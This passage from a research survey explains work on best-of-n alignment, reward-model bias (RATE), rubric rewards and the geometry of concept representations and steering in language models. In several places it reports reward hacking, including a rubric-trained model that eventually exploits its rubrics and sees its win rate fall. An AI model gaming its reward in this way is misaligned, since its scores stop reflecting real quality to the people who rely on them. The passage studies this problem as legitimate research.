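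The best of n candidate answers has a win rate of n/(n+1) against one fresh answer. Each of the n+1 answers is equally likely to be the best overall, and the selected one loses only if the fresh one is best.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance. It takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become and averages this over the new method's answers. Let q be the share of the original model's answers that a given answer beats. Best-of-n makes that answer nq^(n−1) times as likely, and averaging the logarithm gives log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 8, the win rate is about 0.89 and the divergence about 1.20. Doubling n to 16 raises the win rate only to 0.94 but raises the divergence to 1.84.

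Gui and colleagues proved that no method with the same divergence as best-of-n can have a win rate even one percentage point higher. In the published version, they describe best-of-n as equivalent to ordinary reward training with a transformed reward, log q, where q is the probability of beating a random answer from the original model. This reward is almost the same as Wang and colleagues' reward, which uses a chosen reference answer instead of a random one.

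These formulas assume that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), by Ahmad Beirami and colleagues, gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), however large n is, and the win rate levels off at 0.75. A model with only two equally likely answers behaves this way, because extra draws change nothing once best-of-n always returns the better one. The formulas are usually close for real language models because they have so many possible answers.

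The choice of win rate matters more. Win rate counts narrow and large wins equally, which makes sense when the only data are people's choices between pairs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) found that best-of-n may be far from optimal if the size of the reward matters. The soft version sometimes returns a lower-scoring answer, which gives finer control over the trade-off.

Best-of-n also takes a lot of compute, because every reply requires n drafts. BoNBoN trains a model to produce similar answers in a single draft. It draws 8 answers to each training prompt, keeps the best and the worst, and trains on two terms. The first raises the probability of the best answer. The second concerns the ratio of the best answer's probability to the worst's. In theory, best-of-n raises the logarithm of this ratio by (n−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)) on average, which is 18.15 for n = 8, and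 the second term penalises any other change. Without the first term, training can lower both probabilities as long as the worst answer's falls further, and in practice this produced very long answers.

The group tested BoNBoN on Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. In dialogue, it won about 85% of comparisons with the original model, close to the theoretical 89%. At similar win rates, DPO and IPO, two popular methods that also learn from pairs of answers, could nearly double the average length of an answer. The estimated divergence missed much of this change in length, so a method that is optimal by that measure may not change a model's style the least. The group used the same reward model to choose the training answers and judge the results, so the experiment could not detect reward hacking.

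In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also trained a language model to imitate best-of-n, though Veitch was not involved.

### What a reward model responds to

All these methods depend on what the reward model rewards. Many researchers suspect that reward models favour long answers. But long answers may also be better in other ways, so comparing the average scores of long and short answers can be misleading. In *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues, all at Chicago, tried to measure the causal effect of a feature on the score. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrite each answer to change only that feature. But GPT-4o also made other changes, such as correcting typos.

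They demonstrated the problem with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The reward model gave −7.6 to a review that started with a vowel and was full of typos. GPT-4o's rewrite started with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The group then had GPT-4o revise the rewrite so that it started with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect, because neither has typos.

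RATE averages this second comparison over many answers. When the group added more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, the other two methods gave increasingly wrong estimates, while RATE's stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60.

For several leading reward models, RATE gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than the plain comparison did. Much of the supposed preference for long answers may therefore come from how people measured it. One of these models had been designed to correct such biases in another, and by RATE's estimate it reduced the length bias less than it had seemed to.

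RATE is valid if GPT-4o's unwanted changes are the same on average in both directions, and if their effect on the score does not depend on the feature under study. Correcting typos fits the first condition well, but changing length may not. Shortening an answer can remove facts and lengthening it can add them, so the result for length is less certain than the one for vowels. It is also unclear how far a reward model's preferences carry over to a language model trained on it.

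### Errors among the best answers

The 2024 experiments used models that are small by current standards, and the group later moved to newer models and other parts of the training process. In *Let it Calm*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) improved training on maths problems by making the model's word choices more random at the start of each answer and less random towards the end.

In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues returned to reward hacking and asked which of a reward model's errors do the most harm. The team came from Chicago, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the data company Scale AI. They assumed that a faulty reward model gives the right overall spread of scores but puts some answers in the wrong order. Training then weights an answer with score u, on a scale from 0 to 1, in proportion to e^(u/β), where a smaller β means stronger training. If β is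 0.2, the top tenth of answers gets about 40% of the weight and the bottom tenth about 0.4%.

So errors among the best answers matter most. If a reward model ranked the top half of answers in reverse order, very strong training would push the win rate back towards 50%, whereas reversing the bottom half would do almost no harm. This supports Wang and colleagues' concern that differences between very good answers are unreliable. They responded by making those differences count for less, while Zhang and colleagues tried to measure them more accurately.

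The reward comes from a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, wrote the first draft of the rubric from the prompt alone. It then compared two answers from stronger models and added criteria that distinguished them. For a patient with serious symptoms, for instance, it added a criterion that the answer should mention urgent imaging. In the fullest version of the method, GPT-4.1 repeated this comparison in rounds, each time using the two answers that had scored highest so far.

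The group used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. The win rates were as follows, along with scores on HealthBench, a medical test that uses criteria written by experts:

| Answers used to refine the rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
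| One pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| One pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs, from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

Training the model directly on great answers gave 25.8% in health, so the benefit of the rubrics came from more than exposure to stronger models' examples. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won, which probably inflates the win rates. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because their criteria came from experts.

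Better rubrics also matched GPT-4.1's choice between two strong answers more often. Agreement rose from 40.3% to 49.2% with four pairs of great answers, counting ties as errors. The rubrics from varied models gave the best training results but had slightly lower agreement, at 47.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. Even the best rubrics did not match GPT-4.1's choice about half the time. With long enough training, the model still began to exploit the rubrics and its win rate fell, though much later than with the simpler ones.

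## How language models represent concepts: the work with Kiho Park and others

### Concept algebra

RATE examines a reward model only through its scores. Since 2023 Veitch has also studied how models internally represent concepts such as a person's sex or the style of a picture.

This work began with image generators. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, which turns a written prompt into a picture. They based their definition of a concept on how people write captions. Someone notices features of a picture, such as the subject's profession or the artistic style, and writes a caption from them. Each such feature is a concept, a hidden variable that links the text to the picture. A prompt may fix one concept and only influence others. "A nurse" fixes the profession but only makes a hospital background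 likely.

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and adjusts it step by step. Each adjustment follows the gradient ∇ log p(y | x), the direction of change that makes the picture y more probable given the prompt x. Two concepts are *causally separable* if the picture splits into a part that depends on one and a part that depends on the other. The probabilities of the two parts then multiply, so their logarithms add, and the gradient is a sum with a separate term for each concept. Researchers can therefore edit one concept by replacing only its term.

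To isolate the term for sex, the group compared the gradients for "a man" and "a woman". Stable Diffusion almost always drew a man for "a portrait of a mathematician", but it drew both men and women once the group replaced this term with the one for "person". The group also tried 49 unlikely combinations, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting, and asked ten people to rank the results. The raters preferred concept algebra 48% of the time and direct prompting 16% of the time. As the theory predicts, the method failed when the concepts were not separable, such as sex and species, since male deer have antlers and men do not.

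### Three meanings of "linear"

The language-model papers took over this causal definition. A language model turns the text so far, x, into an embedding λ(x). It also has a vector γ(y), known as an *unembedding*, for every word y it could produce next. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be pieces of words.) The probability of y is

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. That sum cancels in a comparison of two words, so

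log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Researchers who said that a model represents a concept linearly had meant three different things. Some meant that the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in the same direction as those for "man" and "woman". Others meant that a linear probe can detect the concept in an embedding, and still others that steering can change the concept without changing other concepts. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proved how the three are related.

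They considered concepts with two values that word pairs can illustrate. For male⇒female, the counterfactual of "king" is "queen". Suppose the differences between the two words' vectors point in one direction, γ_W, for all such pairs. By the equation above, the log odds of "queen" over "king" are then a positive multiple of λ(x)·γ_W, so γ_W is also a linear probe for the concept. Unlike a probe fitted to ordinary text, it doesn't pick up other concepts that happen to be correlated with the target. If French texts were mostly about men, a fitted probe for sex might partly detect French, but γ_W would not.

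Steering needs a vector λ_W with λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every concept Z that is causally separable from W, meaning the two can vary freely. Sex and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. Adding λ_W to the embedding raises the odds of "queen" over "king" but does not change the odds of "roi" over "king". So a concept has one vector for detecting it and another for steering it, and the group needed a way to convert between them.

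### The causal inner product

The conversion requires a geometry, but the ordinary angles between a model's vectors are arbitrary. Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors, and the directions of two concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If every unembedding (a, b) is replaced with (a + b, b) and every embedding (p, q) with (p, q − p), their dot products stay the same, because (a + b)p + b(q − p) = ap + bq. The model therefore makes the same predictions. But the two directions are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the angle between them has changed from 90 to 45 degrees. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't favor either version.

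Park and colleagues chose a geometry in which causally separable concepts are at right angles. They called the rule that defines it a *causal inner product*, and proved that it turns each concept's probe direction into its steering vector. To calculate it, they assumed that if someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept says nothing about its value on a separable one. For instance, learning that the word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. One rule that fits this assumption is

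⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, with every word counted once. The steering vector is then Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.

This rule gives the same angles in any coordinates, because the covariance changes along with the vectors. If Cov(γ) is the identity matrix in the first version of the example, it has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) in the second, and the rule still puts the two concepts at right angles. However, other rules satisfy the assumption equally well, and the group had no principle for choosing between them.

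They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, with 27 concepts including verb tenses, plurals and translations. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the pair they had left out lined up with that direction. The pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction for French⇒Spanish, estimated from single words, also distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the direction for male⇒female did not.

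In one steering test, the text was "Long live the" and the model's most likely next word was "king". As the group added more of the male⇒female vector, "queen" became the most likely and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. In a broader set of prompts, adding the vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" over "king".

### Categories and hierarchies

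Many concepts have no counterfactual pairs like "king" and "queen". For example, there is no word for a dog that is not an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to such concepts. They reasoned that adding a vector for "is an animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "cat", so its dot product with every animal word must be the same. With a suitable choice of origin, its dot product with every other word is zero.

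This condition gives the vector a definite length as well as a direction, so it makes sense to add and subtract concepts. The contrast mammal⇒bird is the bird vector minus the mammal vector. A category with several values is a *polytope*, a shape with one corner for each value, such as a triangle for mammal, bird and fish.

The same reasoning applies to hierarchies. Making the next word more likely to be an animal should not favour birds over mammals, so the animal vector must be perpendicular to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. It must also be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors, so the vector for each kind of animal is the animal vector plus something perpendicular to it. For example, animal could be (1, 0, 0), mammal (1, 1, 0) and bird (1, 0, 1).

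The group tested this on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, using 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each vector from 70% of a concept's words and applied it to the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for others. The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

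The steering results were less clear-cut. Adding the plant⇒animal vector raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only −0.06. But the second figure had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for an individual pair of words often changed by a factor of three or more, even though the changes nearly cancelled out on average.

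### Does the geometry mean anything?

The strongest criticism appeared on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often discuss new work. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* applied the group's code to categories of random, unrelated words and found the same right angles and polytopes. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the argument, finding the same patterns when random vectors replaced the model's unembeddings. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and the method's first step, multiplying by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), pushes the word vectors further towards right angles. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the geometry was a trivial consequence of the method.

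Park replied that the first version of the paper had too few baselines, and the group added several. One replaced the parent concept, such as "animal" for "mammal", with a random one. The right angle then disappeared, so high dimensions alone cannot explain it.

Another control assigned the model's vectors to the wrong words, which turned every category into nonsense, but this time the right angles remained. A two-word example shows why. Suppose two unrelated words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the child category contains only the first word, and the parent contains both. If each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, which is close to the group's method, the child is (1, 0) and the parent is (½, ½). Their difference, (½, −½), is perpendicular to the parent. The critics were therefore right that nonsense categories can produce this pattern, as long as the parent contains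 all the child's words.

The decisive control removed that overlap by estimating each concept from its own random 70% of words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. With the shuffled vectors, the cosine between the parent and the difference fell to around −0.2, where 0 means a right angle. With the real vectors it stayed close to 0, probably because real animal words resemble each other, so leaving some out hardly changes the average.

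Park and colleagues thus have a good answer on hierarchies, but not on polytopes. They drew the polytopes from complete word lists and gave no shuffled version for comparison. Any three points that are not on a line form a triangle, so finding one is weak evidence about meaning. How tightly the words cluster at the corners and how far apart the corners are could be informative. One commenter who repeated the test with random words from Gemma's vocabulary still found polytopes, but smaller ones than for animals. Golechha and colleagues nevertheless described both results as trivially true when they presented their critique at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

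The critics also objected that the vectors for joy and sadness came out roughly perpendicular, although the two are opposites. Park replied that the plot did not include an estimate of the joy vector, and calculated a cosine of 0.22 between the two vectors. A positive value fits the theory, since joy and sadness are both emotions and should share a component. It also does not prevent steering from one to the other, because steering uses the difference between the vectors.

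Park and colleagues derived the hierarchy from what a good concept vector ought to do. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derived a similar geometry from how often words appear near each other in text. They predicted that the directions in which word vectors vary most would separate broad categories, and that directions with less variation would separate narrower ones. They found this pattern in large language models and in word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors. They concluded that hierarchical geometry is real and robust but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. If so, the right angles in the earlier paper may be a good approximation to a pattern with a simpler cause.

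The theory's scope is also narrow. Golechha and colleagues pointed out that concepts such as truthfulness have no obvious single-word pairs, and that "king" and "queen" differ as playing cards as well as in gender. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the hierarchy method cannot handle names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" for the category "baseball player". It proposes a method that can, which maps an example's representation in an earlier layer of the model to its category's representation in a later layer.

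In 2025, Zihao Wang and Veitch asked whether successfully steering a model by editing it at some location shows that the model stores the concept there. The inference seems weak, because a vector added at one point affects every later calculation. It could make the model write "queen" even if the model normally handles the concept of sex somewhere else.

### Dual steering

By 2026 Veitch's group had become more critical of steering. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues wrote that steering methods are often brittle and usually have not matched fine-tuning, which changes the model through further training. They traced part of the problem to the common practice of adding a linear probe to an embedding. A probe is a set of weights for reading embeddings, so it belongs with the unembeddings, and adding it to an embedding mixes two kinds of vector.

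The earlier change of coordinates shows why this matters. Adding the probe (0, 1) to the embedding (2, 3) gives (2, 4). In the new coordinates, the embedding is (2, 1) and the probe is (1, 1), so their sum is (3, 2). But the old sum, (2, 4), becomes (2, 2) in the new coordinates. Adding the probe therefore produces a different edit in each coordinate system, even though the model is effectively the same.

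*Dual steering* avoids this by first converting the embedding λ into φ(λ), the average of all the unembeddings, weighted by each word's probability. This average is the same kind of vector as the probe, so the method adds the probe to it and then finds the embedding that corresponds to the result. Embeddings and converted vectors also behave differently when averaged. In an image-matching model, the midpoint between the embeddings for "a black dog" and "a white dog" favours pictures of a black-and-white dog, while the midpoint between the converted vectors gives a mixture of black dogs and white dogs.

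In practice, the method takes many small steps, each proportional to Cov(γ | λ)⁻¹β. The 2024 steering vector had the same form, but its covariance was fixed and counted every word equally. The new covariance weights each word by its current probability, so it changes at every step.

The group proved that, of all the embeddings that give the probe a chosen reading, dual steering finds one whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions. A stronger guarantee, that it also does the least possible damage to other concepts, requires that the probe give the correct probability of the concept for every relevant embedding and that the concept split every word pair in the same ratio.

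Suppose the next word after "He is my" is "father" with probability 40%, "uncle" with 20% and "friend" with 40%. Steering that moves three-quarters of the male probability to the female words should raise "mother" to 30% and "aunt" to 15%, leaving "father" at 10%, "uncle" at 5% and "friend" at 40%. Real models may not follow this pattern, and real probes are imperfect. The calculation also breaks down when the model is almost certain of a few words, because the covariance then contains almost no variation between "father" and "mother". The group fixed this by adding a small constant to the covariance matrix's diagonal, so the practical method only approximates the theorem's.

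They tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B with changes such as turning English into French and plain verbs into third-person ones. For a text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", they aimed to move probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Ordinary steering did this but temporarily gave a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to". Dual steering moved the probability directly from one form to the other.

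They also used MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches pictures to text, to steer the text "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog. Partway through ordinary steering, the model ranked a picture of a cat and a dog together first. Dual steering instead moved probability from a picture of a cat with a bicycle to a picture of a dog with a bicycle.

In the experiments, dual steering generally preserved other concepts better, though ordinary steering sometimes did nearly as well. This often happened when the steering vector was the difference between the average embeddings of two sets of texts, such as ones beginning "He is the" and "She is the". That difference is also an embedding vector, so adding it does not mix the two kinds of vector.

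The paper also criticises the group's earlier evidence. The 2024 tests measured log odds between pairs of words, which can stay constant while the probabilities change a lot. If "king" falls from 40% to 4% and "King" from 10% to 1%, the odds between them are still 4 to 1, but 45 percentage points of probability have gone to other words. The newer tests therefore measure the whole probability distribution, including how much probability leaves the relevant word pairs.

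Like the earlier papers, this one applies directly only to the final layer, where the embedding determines the next word through the formula above. People often steer models at intermediate layers, whose vectors pass through further calculations before they affect the output. Park and colleagues left open how the geometry of the final layer shapes that of the intermediate layers.
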